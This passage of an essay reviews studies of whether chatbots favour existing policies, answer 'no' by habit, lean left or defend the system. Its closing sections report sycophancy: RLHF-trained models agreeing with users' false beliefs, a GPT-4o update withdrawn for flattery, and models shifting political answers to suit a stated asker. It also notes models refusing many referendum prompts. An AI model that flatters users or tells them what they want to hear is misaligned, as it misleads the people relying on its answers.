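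University of Waterloo's *AI chatbots hesitant to recommend change* (2026) also reports that chatbots recommended electric cars more often to users in Norway than to users in Canada, but in both countries less often than people already buy them. A model trained on text from a few years ago would lag behind sales in this way even if it had no preference for the status quo. The evidence for status quo bias therefore comes mainly from the policy trade-offs, where the researchers controlled the framing.

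### How models voted in Swiss referenda

In *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, Barmettler (2026) gave nine leading models the official texts of 48 proposals that the Swiss voted on in federal referenda between March 2021 and March 2026. The models had to answer "Ja" or "Nein", or the equivalent in French, Italian or Romansh, without explanation. In the main condition they saw only a summary paragraph. Gemini refused 98% of these prompts in German, which left eight models.

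The table shows the percentage of proposals that each model accepted in each language and how often its German answers matched the result of the real vote.

| Model | German | French | Italian | Romansh | Matched the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 48% | 48% | 46% | 46% | 98% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 50% | 46% | 50% | 48% | 96% |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 45% | 52% | 51% | 46% | 85% |
| Command A | 50% | 50% | 40% | 54% | 79% |
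| Llama 4 Maverick | 65% | 54% | 94% | 58% | 73% |
| Mistral Large | 17% | 19% | 38% | 82% | 71% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 54% | 60% | 56% | 58% | 70% |
| Grok 4.20 | 6% | 17% | 10% | 13% | 60% |

In German, Grok accepted 3 of the 48 proposals and Mistral accepted 8. No other model departed significantly from an even split. The proposals' political direction doesn't explain these two exceptions. Barmettler classified 23 of the proposals as progressive and 17 as conservative. Grok rejected 91% of the progressive ones and 94% of the conservative ones, and Mistral rejected 78% and 88%.

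An even split is an odd benchmark, because half of all proposals need not deserve to pass. Swiss voters may be a better one. Barmettler's figures imply that they accepted 22 of the 48 proposals, or 46%, so most of the other six models were slightly more willing to accept change than voters were. But with only 48 votes, a model had to accept about a third of the proposals or fewer to fall significantly below an even split, so a mild bias could have gone unnoticed.

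Barmettler also gave models Smartvote, a questionnaire that helps Swiss voters compare candidates for parliament, and they agreed most with left-wing parties. On the referenda, their agreement with the Social Democrats was 37 percentage points lower than on Smartvote, while their agreement with the centre-right FDP was only 6 points lower. Five of the eight models were closest to a centrist party, Die Mitte, on the referenda. Part of the drop in agreement comes from the format, since Smartvote has four answer options and a referendum has two.

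Barmettler suggests another reason for the shift. Left-wing parties recommend change more often than other parties, so a model that rejects more proposals when given concrete trade-offs will seem to move towards the centre. This explanation fits Grok and Mistral well, but it fits the other six models less well because they accepted roughly as many proposals as they rejected.

### Did the models remember the results?

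GPT-5.4 matched the real result in 47 of 48 votes, and Claude in 46. Few political experts would do that well from a one-paragraph summary. Both models probably learned many of the results from news reports in their training data.

Barmettler checked whether the models were remembering results by comparing votes held before each model's release with votes held after it, which the model could not have remembered. Command A matched 80% of the earlier results and 75% of the later ones, and Llama matched 75% and 62.5%. Neither drop is statistically significant, but each model had only eight later votes. The check also provides little evidence about GPT-5.4 and Claude, whose records are the most suspicious.

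Remembering the results can't explain why Grok and Mistral voted "Nein" so often, because a model that repeated the results would have accepted 22 proposals. A model that rejected everything would have matched 54% of the results, not far below Grok's 60%.

However, memory of the results could hide a status quo bias in the other models. The Swiss public accepted almost as many proposals as it rejected, so a model that repeats the public's decisions will show a near-even split too, even if it would favour the status quo on proposals it had never seen. The finding that six of the eight models showed no significant tendency is therefore weaker than it looks, especially for GPT-5.4 and Claude. Researchers could avoid this problem by testing models on invented proposals or ones that have not yet gone to a vote.

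The match rates also imply that Swiss voters accepted all 11 proposals that Grok or Mistral accepted in German. If Mistral had picked its eight at random, voters would have accepted all eight about once in 1,200 tries. So the two models weren't answering "Nein" mechanically. Either they accepted a proposal only when the case for it was unusually strong, or they had memorised some of the results, which occasionally outweighed their usual answer.

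More information seems to have made Grok slightly more likely to accept proposals. When given the full booklet, with arguments for and against, it accepted 25% of the 36 proposals it answered. Its low acceptance rate may therefore be partly due to the short summaries, although this result depends on seven changed answers.

### Inaction and "no" in moral dilemmas

In *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) reported four studies that tested for omission bias. They also found that most of the models had a separate bias towards answering "no". The studies weren't about existing policy as such, but they help to interpret the others.

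In the first study, 285 Americans and four models (GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1) responded to 22 dilemmas. Thirteen were moral dilemmas, on subjects such as assisted dying and whistleblowing, in which the best overall outcome conflicted with a moral rule. Dolan (2025) reports in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* that the models endorsed inaction more often than people did, whether or not acting would break a rule.

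In the other nine dilemmas, such as whether to save water during a drought, self-interest conflicted with the common good. People chose the unselfish option about half the time, whether or not it required them to act. The models also chose it about half the time when it required action, but 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For 'Good' Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* reports that they chose it 99.25% of the time when it required doing nothing, a difference that generosity alone can't explain.

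The second study, with 474 people, reworded the dilemmas so that a "yes" to one version meant the same as a "no" to the other. The third, with 491 people, did the same with everyday problems adapted from a Reddit forum. For example, would you leave an important call to help your roommate? Would you stay on the call instead of helping? Someone who answers "no" to both contradicts themselves.

On the everyday problems, this kind of rewording shifted people's answers by an average of 4.6 percentage points and the four models' answers by between 9.8 and 33.7 points. An earlier version of the paper, *Large Language Models Amplify Human Biases in Moral Decision-Making*, names GPT-4o as an exception to the bias towards "no".

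The fourth study compared three versions of Llama 3.1 to look for the cause. The version tuned as a chatbot showed both omission bias and the bias towards "no". The base model and Centaur, a version trained further on data from psychology experiments, showed neither, so further training does not always produce these biases.

Maier told Dolan that efforts to make the model behave well as a chatbot had "induced the biases". This supports the hypothesis more directly than the Waterloo and Swiss studies do, because they tested only finished models. But the comparison covers only one family of models, and it can't show that raters' approval was responsible, because chatbot tuning includes instruction tuning as well as approval-based training.

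### Could a habit of saying "no" explain everything?

Status quo bias, omission bias and a habit of saying "no" often produce the same answer. The table shows how a model with just one of them would respond to three questions about a country where local school funding is the law.

| Question | Status quo bias | Omission bias | Habit of saying "no" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Should the legislature replace local funding? | No | No | No |
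| Should the legislature keep local funding? | Yes | Yes | No |
| Local funding expires in December. Should the legislature renew it? | Yes | No | No |

Asking models only whether to replace a law can't separate a preference for existing law from a preference for answering "Nein". Nearly all referenda have this problem, because a "Nein" usually leaves the law as it is. Barmettler calls the behaviour of Grok and Mistral "change-aversion". The results rule out a simple left-right bias, but not a preference for the word "Nein". Switzerland's votes on its Covid-19 Act would be worth examining separately, because that law was already in force and accepting it meant keeping it.

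Mistral accepted 17% of the proposals in German and 82% of those it answered in Romansh. It refused 42% of the Romansh prompts, but even if every refusal counts as a "no", its acceptance rate in Romansh is still about 48%. A settled preference for current Swiss law should not depend on the language of the question, so Mistral's result looks at least partly like a quirk of how it answers. Grok accepted few proposals in any language, so a quirk involving one German word is unlikely to explain its result, but it could still have a general tendency to answer "no".

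Smartvote could provide another check because its questions also include proposed changes, such as a national minimum wage of 4,000 francs a month. If Grok and Mistral accept many of those proposals, they don't simply reject whatever they are asked about.

The interpretation of the Waterloo study depends entirely on how its prompts about existing plans were worded. In ScholarPeer's example, the staffer asks whether to *repeal* the turbine pause, so "no" preserves the status quo in both versions. A chatbot that answered "no" to 68% of these questions, whatever they were about, would keep 68% of existing plans and adopt 32% of new ones. Both figures are within two percentage points of the study's actual results, 70% and 34%.

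The University of Waterloo gives a different description. It says researchers asked models whether to *proceed* with a plan, and the models said "yes" to 70% of existing plans and 34% of new ones. With that wording, a habit of saying "no" would lower both figures but could not create a gap between them, so the status quo bias would be real.

Cheung and colleagues found that swapping "yes" and "no" in moral dilemmas moved models' answers by 9.8 to 33.7 points, which gives a rough idea of how much the repeal wording could matter. If the Waterloo chatbots' answers shifted by as much, and all the prompts about existing plans asked about repeal, the wording would account for between about a quarter and nearly all of the 36-point gap. The researchers used two phrasings for each scenario, so comparing the results by phrasing might settle the question.

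The same problem affects the largest test of omission bias so far. *OMIT the Action* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2026) gave eight models 218 dilemmas, each in two versions. In one dilemma, a friend is ready to put down a badly injured deer. One version asks whether you will have the friend do it, and the other asks whether you will stop the friend, who is about to do it anyway. A model was counted as biased on a dilemma if it chose inaction both times, which happened in 6% to 55% of dilemmas, depending on the model. But inaction always meant answering "no", so a model that had no omission bias but always said "no" would have been counted as biased on every dilemma.

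These rates are also higher than they would be for ordinary dilemmas, because the researchers selected scenarios on which simulated philosophers disagreed. The average rate of bias was 30% on those scenarios and 17% on a random sample. Larger models were less biased than smaller ones from the same family. Llama's rate, for example, was 49% for the version with 8 billion parameters and 11% for the one with 70 billion.

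### Newer models don't all lean towards "no"

Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, shows that yes-no bias differs between models, so researchers can't apply the same correction to all of them. Huang asked ten recent models about 20 moral dilemmas in many equivalent forms, swapping "approve" with "oppose", changing the order of the options and replacing "yes" and "no" with neutral labels such as A and B.

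On a scale where 1 is the strongest possible pull, Claude Sonnet 4.5 without extended reasoning had a pull of 0.70 towards the word "no" and 0.21 towards whichever option came last. It showed no clear preference for rejection once the options had neutral labels. At its lowest reasoning setting, GPT-5.6 Luna gave answers to the yes/no questions that looked nearly balanced, but with neutral labels it favoured the affirmative verdict by 0.42. Such a model might look too eager for change in a referendum.

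These biases were largest where a model rated the two courses of action similarly, and mostly disappeared where it clearly preferred one. Political trade-offs are often close calls. *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* (Oh and Demberg, 2025) similarly found that relabelling "Case 1" and "Case 2" as "(A)" and "(B)" could change models' moral judgements.

Barmettler's instruction to answer with one word probably gave such habits more influence. In Huang's experiment, substantial reasoning before the answer reduced Sonnet 4.5's combined pull by 0.70. Lee and colleagues found that asking models to reason step by step, or to state a moral principle first, lowered average omission bias, while asking them to answer first and then argue against their answer raised it.

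Free-text answers seem more reliable. When Huang let models state a decision in their own words, the models nearly always committed to one, and their decisions agreed well with their separate numerical ratings. The Waterloo researchers sorted written advice into categories, which suggests that their chatbots could also answer in their own words. A bias towards the word "no" is therefore less of a worry in their study than in the Swiss one, but it is still possible, since a chatbot can begin its advice with "No" and then justify that answer.

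A test without any yes/no question gives better evidence that the bias is real. *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents* (2023, since updated with newer models) adapts an experiment by Samuelson and Zeckhauser in which people divide a budget between car safety and highways. Simulated people chose among four allocations, each presented in turn as the current budget. All the models favoured whichever allocation was current, though GPT-4o did so less than the others.

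However, the models in the budget test were role-playing as people, and the original experiment is famous, so they may have reproduced what people do, or what psychologists expect people to do. A chatbot answering as itself might give different advice. Together with the Waterloo results, the budget test makes it likely that some models favour existing policies, but the evidence doesn't support a precise estimate of how strongly.

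### People do it too

*Status Quo Bias Impedes Active Travel Policy* (2023) reports the same effect in human judgements. In this Irish experiment, a large, nationally representative sample evaluated a town layout that put walking and cycling ahead of driving. Some participants read that the layout was already in place, and others read that it was planned. People rated the planned layout lower, although the descriptions were otherwise identical. The difference was larger than the one associated with being a cyclist or a regular driver.

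Nobody in this experiment had to choose between "yes" and "no", so a habit of saying "no" can't explain the difference. Some of the difference may be sensible. People can infer from an existing layout that the town managed to build it and still functions, while a planned one may go over budget or never be finished. People and chatbots may make the same inference about an existing policy.

The Irish and Waterloo results use different scales, so they don't show whether chatbots are more biased than people. The comparison by Cheung and colleagues is more direct because people and models answered the same dilemmas. The models had the stronger omission bias. Researchers could easily make the same comparison for status quo bias by giving the Waterloo prompts to a sample of the public.

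The Irish result also shows that some people's reactions depend on which policy is already in place, as the hypothesis requires. People who think better of a layout because it exists would probably also think better of an answer that recommends keeping it.

That is still a guess about raters, because the participants evaluated a town rather than a chatbot's advice. People with the same bias also wrote the training text, so a base model could pick it up before anyone rates its answers. In the Llama comparison, the base model didn't show omission bias, which is evidence against this second explanation for that bias, but the comparison didn't test whether the base model preferred existing policies.

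### Keeping a policy without calling it just

A chatbot can recommend keeping the turbine pause without calling it fair. Its reasons might be that repealing the policy would start a fight with conservation groups for a gain of 1%, or that the staffer's government has already paid for the necessary software. These are reasons against changing the policy now, and someone could accept them and still think the original decision was a mistake.

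A Swiss citizen may think the pension system is unjust but still vote against a reform because it is badly drafted. Grok gave only one-word answers, so we can't tell whether it rejected proposals for reasons like that or because it considered the existing policies fair. Grok rejected both progressive and conservative proposals, which resembles a failure of Bostrom and Ord's reversal test, in which someone opposes both more and less of the same thing. But the 48 proposals covered many different subjects, so Grok wasn't necessarily rejecting opposite changes to the same law.

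Omission bias resembles system justification even less. A model may rate the likely outcome of inaction as terrible and still not recommend intervening, only because it treats causing harm as worse than allowing it.

The Waterloo answers could help connect the two claims, because they are written advice and one of their four topics is equality. Researchers could have people read the reasons in each answer without knowing whether the plan was new or old. If the chatbots mostly favour existing plans because change is disruptive or uncertain, they have a status quo bias, or perhaps a reasonable caution. If they call a trade-off fair when it is current policy and unfair when it is a proposal, they are justifying the system.

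## If models lean left, can they also defend the status quo?

Conservatives tend to score higher than left-wing people on system justification scales, and most political tests place chatbots left of centre. This is a serious objection to the hypothesis, because a model that learned to defend existing arrangements should presumably sound conservative, at least in countries with a lot of inequality.

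How much the objection matters depends on what the tests measure. The same left-wing answer about school funding can mean opposing the existing system in one country and supporting it in another. A model could also criticise the distribution of wealth while expressing trust in the courts and parliament that maintain it.

### The Washington Post test

In June 2026 The Washington Post asked six models more than two dozen political questions, limiting each answer to 30 words. The questions came from the perceived-slant study by Westwood, Grimmer and Hall. A reporter recorded whether each answer contained left-leaning arguments, right-leaning ones or both (Schaul 2026, *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*). The percentages below come from The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*.

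| Model | Answers with only left-leaning arguments |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 80% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 70% |
| Arya (from Gab, a right-wing social network) | 50% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 43% |
| Grok 4.3 | 40% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7% |

GPT-5.5 gave a purely right-leaning answer only once. Gemini never did, and presented both sides in the other 93% of its answers.

GPT-5.5's recommendations matter more here than how often it leaned left. It supported abolishing the Electoral College, raising taxes on the wealthy, adopting single-payer health care and overturning Citizens United, the 2010 Supreme Court decision that loosened limits on corporate spending in elections. All of these would change existing American arrangements, some drastically. A model with a strong, general status quo bias would not answer like this, and neither would one that avoided taking sides.

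OpenAI and Google said they could not reproduce the one-sided answers, and Anthropic objected that Claude normally has more room for context. The 30-word limit probably encouraged one-sided answers but didn't force them, since Gemini nearly always included both sides.

### 148,000 texts about Swedish politics

The same companies' models looked much less left-wing in a Swedish study. In *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance*, Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2026) tested six models on 107 policy propositions before Sweden's September election. Most of the propositions came from online questionnaires that match voters with parties. The researchers combined each one with 77 writing tasks, such as a speech, an opinion piece or an Instagram caption. Every prompt had a neutral version, one calling the proposition a good idea and one calling it a bad idea. Another model classified the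 148,302 responses by how far they supported the proposition, but the researchers have not finished checking its labels against human ones.

With neutral prompts, OpenAI's model gave mostly balanced text on 77 of the 107 issues. It was the most neutral in the Swedish test, but OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the most one-sided in the Post's test. Grok gave mostly one-sided support for the proposition on 50 issues, and DeepSeek did so on 38. No model mostly opposed any proposition.

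Most of the propositions call for a change, so this result counts against status quo bias, but the prompts meant to be neutral were not very neutral, which weakens the evidence. The paper's example asks for an argumentative essay on why Sweden should adopt the euro, so a model that writes in favour may just be following the instruction.

The scores support this explanation. On a scale from −2 to +2, the five models other than Grok averaged +0.83 for introducing a third legal gender and +0.79 for repealing the Gender Recognition Act, two positions that rarely go together. They also averaged +0.63 for allowing prison sentences for children. In this format, models tended to support whatever they were asked to write about, the opposite of the habit of saying "no" in the moral dilemmas.

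When the prompt specified a side, models took that side slightly more often if it was against the proposition. Averaged over the six models, responses supported the proposition 88% of the time when the prompt called it a good idea, and opposed it 98% of the time when the prompt called it a bad idea. Every model showed this gap. The gap could reflect a mild status quo bias, since arguing against a proposition usually means arguing against change. But models may also have added objections when told to praise harsh ideas, such as life sentences for teenagers, or they may find any proposal easier to criticise than to defend.

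A few of the propositions could help separate these explanations. One says that owners of independent schools should be allowed to make profits, which Swedish law has long permitted. Another would ban dividends in tax-funded schools, health care and social care. If models argue more wholeheartedly for the first than against it, and against the second than for it, they are defending the status quo. If they argue more wholeheartedly against both, they are simply better at criticism.

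### Are the models in the middle of Swedish politics?

All six models were closest to the Social Democrats, but none of the differences between parties was statistically significant for any model. Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026) reports that the models often end up towards the middle of Swedish politics.

The way the researchers measured distance may partly explain that description. They coded a party's position on each issue as −2, −1, +1 or +2, and averaged the gap between the party and the model. A model that wrote only neutral text would score 0 on every issue, so its distance would be 1 from a party whose answers were all mild and 2 from a party whose answers were all strong. It would be closest to the party with the mildest answers, whatever that party's politics. The actual distances, 1.45 to 1.92, fall within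 the range a neutral model would produce, so a model's closeness to a moderate party is weak evidence that it shares that party's views.

Moa Johansson, one of the researchers, told Chalmers that most of the companies seem to aim for "fairly neutral and inoffensive texts". This fits the idea that models avoid taking sides, but she was describing what the companies seem to want, not how they train models to write that way.

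### What models will and won't argue for

Other recent tests also find that models lean left, though often mildly. In *Measuring Argument Salience in LLM Responses* (2026), four models opened 52% to 68% of their open-ended answers with an argument from the left or libertarian side, where an even split would be 50%. In *PoliticsBench* (2026), which used multi-turn role-play, seven of eight models scored between 19 and 39 on a scale from −100 (most conservative) to +100 (most liberal). The eighth, Grok, showed no significant lean. How liberal a model appears also depends on the comparison group. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) found most models moderate compared with Supreme Court justices but strikingly liberal compared with ordinary voters.

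A model's average position doesn't show which views it refuses to express. To find out, Azzopardi and Moshfeghi (2025), in *POW*, had 27 models write essays on the 62 propositions of the Political Compass, an online test with an economic left-right axis and a social authoritarian-libertarian axis. The models wrote first without a role and then in eight extreme political roles. The share of the compass each model covered ranged from under 1% to 67%.

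Most models rarely argued for authoritarian positions, or for free markets combined with social liberalism, even when told to, but most were willing to argue for extreme left-liberal positions. If training had taught models to stay close to existing arrangements, they should have resisted those extreme positions too. Combining free markets with social liberalism is also fairly ordinary in Western countries, so models that defended those countries' existing systems should have argued for it readily.

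This evidence is limited because it comes from models playing a role rather than giving advice. A model that can write a manifesto for abolishing private schools might still advise a user to leave the school system alone.

### Does harmlessness training force models to the left?

Hagendorff (2025) argues in *On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models* that this lean is unavoidable. Developers train models to be harmless, helpful and honest. Preventing harm and unfairness is a central concern of the left, while developers don't instruct models to honour authority, loyalty or tradition. Honesty has a similar effect, because denying climate change or the effectiveness of vaccines is more common on the far right. Hagendorff concludes that a harmless and honest model must lean left, and that a developer who removed the lean would make the model more harmful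 or less truthful.

If Hagendorff is right, the training that makes answers inoffensive also makes models critical of inequality, which would count against the hypothesis. But Hagendorff's "must" is too strong, since Gemini gave both sides in nearly all its answers to the Post. Hagendorff could reply that giving both sides made Gemini less harmless, since it was the only model to offer an argument for conquering territory. That reply is reasonable for conquest but not for the Electoral College, where neither answer is obviously harmful or dishonest.

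Developers can also change a model's lean on particular issues. Grok took an exclusively right-leaning position on trans rights in the Post's test, and The Decoder notes that this matches Elon Musk's public stance. In Sweden, Grok scored +1.22 on requiring health and education staff to report undocumented migrants, while the other five models averaged −0.03.

The premise that preventing harm leads to left-wing policies is also doubtful. Longer prison sentences harm prisoners but may protect future victims, so people who care equally about harm can disagree about them. Barmettler cites a 2024 study by Ceron and colleagues in which models leaned left on welfare and the environment but right on law and order. Hagendorff also cites research linking left-wing governments to less inequality and better public health. Even if left-wing policies caused those results, training would favour the policies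 only if raters or developers knew about the effect and rewarded support for them.

The claim that developers leave out authority is partly wrong. OpenAI's evaluation instructions for InstructGPT listed harm to important institutions among the harms to avoid. Hagendorff also describes honesty as following the best evidence or "expert consensus", which often means trusting universities and health agencies. So if the argument is right, we should expect a model whose answers oppose inequality but treat some established institutions as trustworthy.

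### Disliking inequality while trusting institutions

Suppose a chatbot answers our school question like this: "The funding gap is unfair. The legislature should appoint a commission and narrow the gap over ten years." The goal is left-wing, the method is gradual, and the answer assumes the legislature is the right body to fix the problem. A political test would probably record only the goal.

This answer calls the school funding gap unfair, so it isn't system justification on that issue. But the same model might also answer that the legislature represents everyone fairly and that protests are unnecessary. It would then be defending the political system while criticising one of its results. People make this distinction too, as some Trump voters apparently did in 2016.

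A model that leans left can therefore still prefer gradual change and call political institutions fair. A left lean is much harder to reconcile with calling large economic inequalities fair. If the hypothesis is that training on human approval makes models defend those inequalities, the objection that models lean left succeeds for models like GPT-5.5, at least in the United States.

The country matters because supporting tax-funded health care means criticising existing arrangements in the United States but largely defending them in Sweden. Bruinsma and colleagues note that in a similar American study all the models were closer to the Democrats than to the Republicans, and suggest that their own result differed partly because Sweden is further left.

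The table shows what each tendency predicts for a country with large inequalities.

| Topic | Left lean | Centrism | System justification | Data on models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Redistribution | The rich should pay more | A small change, or both sides | Present differences in wealth are fair | Yes. GPT-5.5 supported higher taxes on the wealthy |
| Policing | Police need stricter limits | Some limits, some new powers | Police already treat people fairly | Partial. Studies cover penalties, not whether policing is fair |
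| Trust in institutions | Depends on the institution | Moderate trust | High trust | Very little, and all indirect |
| Radical reform | Yes, if it increases equality | No, because it goes too far | No, because the system is basically sound | Partial. GPT-5.5 would abolish the Electoral College, but earlier chatbots preferred modest environmental reforms |

Centrism and system justification both predict that a model will reject radical reform, so telling them apart depends more on the model's reasons than on its answer. A test can easily obscure this difference. *Think Again! The Effect of Test-Time Compute on Preferences, Opinions, and Beliefs* (2025) placed most models on the progressive side of an axis running from reform, inclusivity and equality to tradition, authority and stability. A model that favored both equality and stability would have no clear place on that axis.

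The evidence is weakest for trust in institutions, although that is where a left-leaning model would be most likely to defend the system. In the Swiss referendum study, models agreed with the government's recommendation on 48% to 89% of the votes. This may not be deference, because DeepSeek agreed with the centrist party Die Mitte almost as often (88.4%) as with the government (89.1%). Barmettler therefore attributes the pattern to centrism.

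*Do Androids Dream of Unseen Puppeteers?* (2025) gave several open models a questionnaire about conspiracies. Their answers were broadly like people's, though several models agreed with some of the statements more than people did. This is slight evidence against the models having unusually high trust in institutions, but someone can suspect secret plots in general and still trust their own country's courts.

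### Do models choose equality when they divide things up?

A model that endorses equality may still not choose it in practice. In *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models*, Hosseini and Khanna (2025) asked four models from 2024 for the fairest way to divide items, and sometimes money, among a few people. They compared the models' answers with people's answers to the same problems in an earlier experiment. In one problem, three people share three items and five units of money. The table shows what each item is worth to each person.

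| | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person A | 45 | 30 | 25 |
| Person B | 35 | 40 | 25 |
| Person C | 50 | 5 | 45 |

If A gets item 1, B gets item 2 and C gets item 3, they receive 45, 40 and 45. Giving B the money brings everyone to 45. People proposed this equal division 55% of the time, GPT-4o 8% and Gemini 1.5 Pro 2%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3 never proposed it.

The models' explanations suggest a fairly innocent cause. The models often handed out items one at a time, each to someone who valued it highly. Following that method strictly in this problem gives C two items and A none. In nearly all the other problems, someone could have gained from a change to the equal division without anyone losing, so a model that passed over equality there may have been avoiding waste rather than tolerating unfairness.

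When the researchers offered a menu of divisions instead, GPT-4o picked the perfectly equal one more than 60% of the time in each of five problems, and Claude did so more than 70% of the time in four of them. Gemini and Llama almost never did. So GPT-4o and Claude could recognise an equal division as fair but rarely produced one. Similarly, a model that agrees with equality on a questionnaire might still design an unequal tax reform. Newer models may well have closed the gap, since mistakes in reasoning caused part of it.

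None of this is evidence of system justification, because nobody owned anything at the start. Researchers could adapt the problem by telling one copy of a model that C already owns items 1 and 3, and telling another copy that someone has proposed giving them to C. If the first copy rates C's share as fairer than the second does, the model is rating a distribution as fairer because it already exists. The prompt should say that C received the items by chance, since otherwise the higher rating could reflect a reasonable assumption that C had earned them.

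### Do models protect whoever is worst off?

A model that sounds egalitarian could be applying a principle or repeating familiar opinions about familiar groups. *Justice After Identity* (Neuman, 2026) proposes a test to distinguish the two, but reports no results from it. Researchers would describe a fictional society with invented groups, such as the Orins, Belans and Taves, and specify each group's size, income, health and opportunities. They could then reverse the usual history, so that a formerly dominant group is the poorest and a formerly marginalised group controls most of the resources.

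An egalitarian model should help whoever is poorest now. A model that has learned to favour historically marginalised groups may still favour one that is now rich. A system-justifying model should call the present ranking fair in both versions. The test would distinguish system justification from two kinds of left-leaning answer that look identical on an ordinary questionnaire.

If approval-based training made models more likely to help whichever group was poorest, that would be stronger evidence against the hypothesis than any Political Compass result.

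### Are progressive views the established ones?

A defender of the hypothesis could reply that left-leaning answers do support the status quo, because progressive views are the established ones in universities, large technology companies and much of the media. Neuman makes the related point that a model that constantly appeals to rights, inclusion and equality may reflect the professional norms of educational and technological institutions.

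This argument has some merit. The people who write training documents, rating instructions and published principles often work in such institutions, and a model could learn their norms without weighing the alternatives. But a model can repeat a university's views on inequality without calling the country's distribution of wealth fair. Someone who advocates a wealth tax opposes existing tax law, even if the idea is popular among their colleagues.

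The reply makes the hypothesis untestable if its defenders choose the relevant system after seeing the model's answer. They could count a defence of local school funding as support for the law, and criticism of it as support for the consensus among education researchers. So researchers have to name the arrangement and the institution in advance, and say which answers would show that the model isn't defending them.

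A narrower, testable version is that models adopt the established view of relevant professionals even when it conflicts with left-wing opinion. Rent control is a good example because most economists are critical of it and many people on the left support it. Azzopardi and Moshfeghi cite a 2023 study in which ChatGPT supported rent controls, a position closer to the left's than to the economists'. That is only one answer from an old model, and a proper test would need many such issues, including some where the professional view is to the left of the public's and some where it is to the right.

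## Do models defend the system, or agree with whoever is asking?

Sycophancy means adjusting an answer to match what the user appears to believe or want to hear. A sycophantic model would criticise local school funding to a parent who resents it and defend it to a parent who likes it. A model that justifies the system would defend it to both. A test with only one kind of questioner can't distinguish these models.

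Training on human approval can make a model defend the system or agree with whoever is asking. In the invented school example, the balanced answer rose to 55% of answers because the reward was the average approval of critics, defenders and moderates. Suppose instead that users rate the answers to their own questions, and some mention their views first. When a user has called local funding unfair, the reward is the approval of critics alone, who strongly prefer the critical answer. With the same starting model and a beta of 0.1, about 98% of answers to these users would be critical.

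Users who mention no view would still get the balanced answer 55% of the time, if they are the same mix of people as before. So the same training could make a model even-handed with users who don't state a view and agreeable to those who do, without favouring existing arrangements overall.

### Do reward models prefer agreement?

Perez and colleagues found in 2022 that models often give the answer a user prefers, and that RLHF can make this worse, according to *Framing the Narrative* (Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026). In 2023, Sharma and colleagues studied five leading assistants and found that all five were sycophantic across a range of writing tasks, according to *Semantic Reward Collapse and the Preservation of Epistemic Integrity* (2026). They also analysed a set of human comparisons released by Anthropic. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?*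 (2026) reports that raters were more likely to prefer answers that matched the user's beliefs.

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira and colleagues, February 2026) applies the covariance result given earlier to users' false beliefs. Under weak training pressure, a model agrees with these beliefs more often if the reward model scores answers that agree higher, on average, than answers that correct the user.

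Raters can prefer agreement in most comparisons without creating this gap in rewards. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the gap depends on the average log-odds that raters prefer an agreeing answer to a correcting one, and lopsided results weigh heavily in that average. For example, suppose raters prefer the agreeing answer 60% of the time in nine pairings out of ten, but only 1% of the time in the tenth, where the agreeing answer is outrageous. The average is 0.9 × 0.41 − 0.1 × 4.60, or about −0.09, so the reward model would give correcting answers a higher reward on average.

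Shapira and colleagues tested how often the gap favours agreement in practice. They took factual questions and either added a user's mistaken belief ("I think the answer is X but I'm really not sure") or had the user challenge a first answer. For each prompt, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, then scored them all with publicly available reward models. The answers that agreed had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of prompts.

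The gap also predicted behaviour. When the researchers sampled several answers and kept the highest-scoring one, agreement became more common on prompts where the reward favoured it and less common on the rest.

These reward models therefore favoured correction on most prompts. But the questions had right answers, which gave the raters behind the models a reason to prefer correction. Nobody can correct a user's opinion about the fairness of school funding in the same way, so reward models may well favour agreement on a larger share of political questions, though Shapira and colleagues didn't measure that.

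### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main ChatGPT model, that added users' thumbs-up ratings to its training. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* recounts that OpenAI withdrew the update after the model became so flattering that it was unreliable. Shapira and colleagues cite reports, including OpenAI's, that blame such failures on giving too much weight to short-term signals of what users like.

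The case fits their conjecture that sycophancy is worse when the people who write the prompts also rate the answers. A user with a mistaken belief often prefers an answer that agrees with it, while an independent rater may not hold that belief. One update can't test the conjecture, though, because nobody released a version that differed only in the ratings.

The update is also a poor example of system justification, because its fault was praising and agreeing with individual users, presumably including those who thought society was deeply flawed.

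### Six models and a conservative asker

Models lean left under neutral prompts, but that lean looks less fixed when the prompt states the asker's politics. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, gave six models 500 American survey questions on which Democrats and Republicans differ most, and compared the models' answers with those of real Democrats and Republicans. Some prompts began "As a conservative Republican, I want your view on the following question", some presented the asker as a progressive Democrat, and the rest didn't identify the asker.

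| Who is asking | Questions on which the model's answer was closer to Democrats' (range across models) |
|---|---|
| Progressive Democrat | 85–93% |
| Nobody named | 70–77% |
| Conservative Republican | 14–43% |

The models moved about eight times as far right for the conservative as left for the progressive, measured by the distance between the models' answers and each party's. That ratio is unstable because the leftward movement was tiny, and almost exactly zero when the researchers averaged four runs. The imbalance is much smaller in the table.

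As Törnberg and Schimmel acknowledge, much of the imbalance is probably a ceiling effect, because models that already answer like Democrats have little room to move left. Models that leaned further left also moved further right for the conservative (a correlation of 0.80), which fits this explanation. But the correlation is partly built in, because if all the models ended up in the same place, those that started further left would have moved further.

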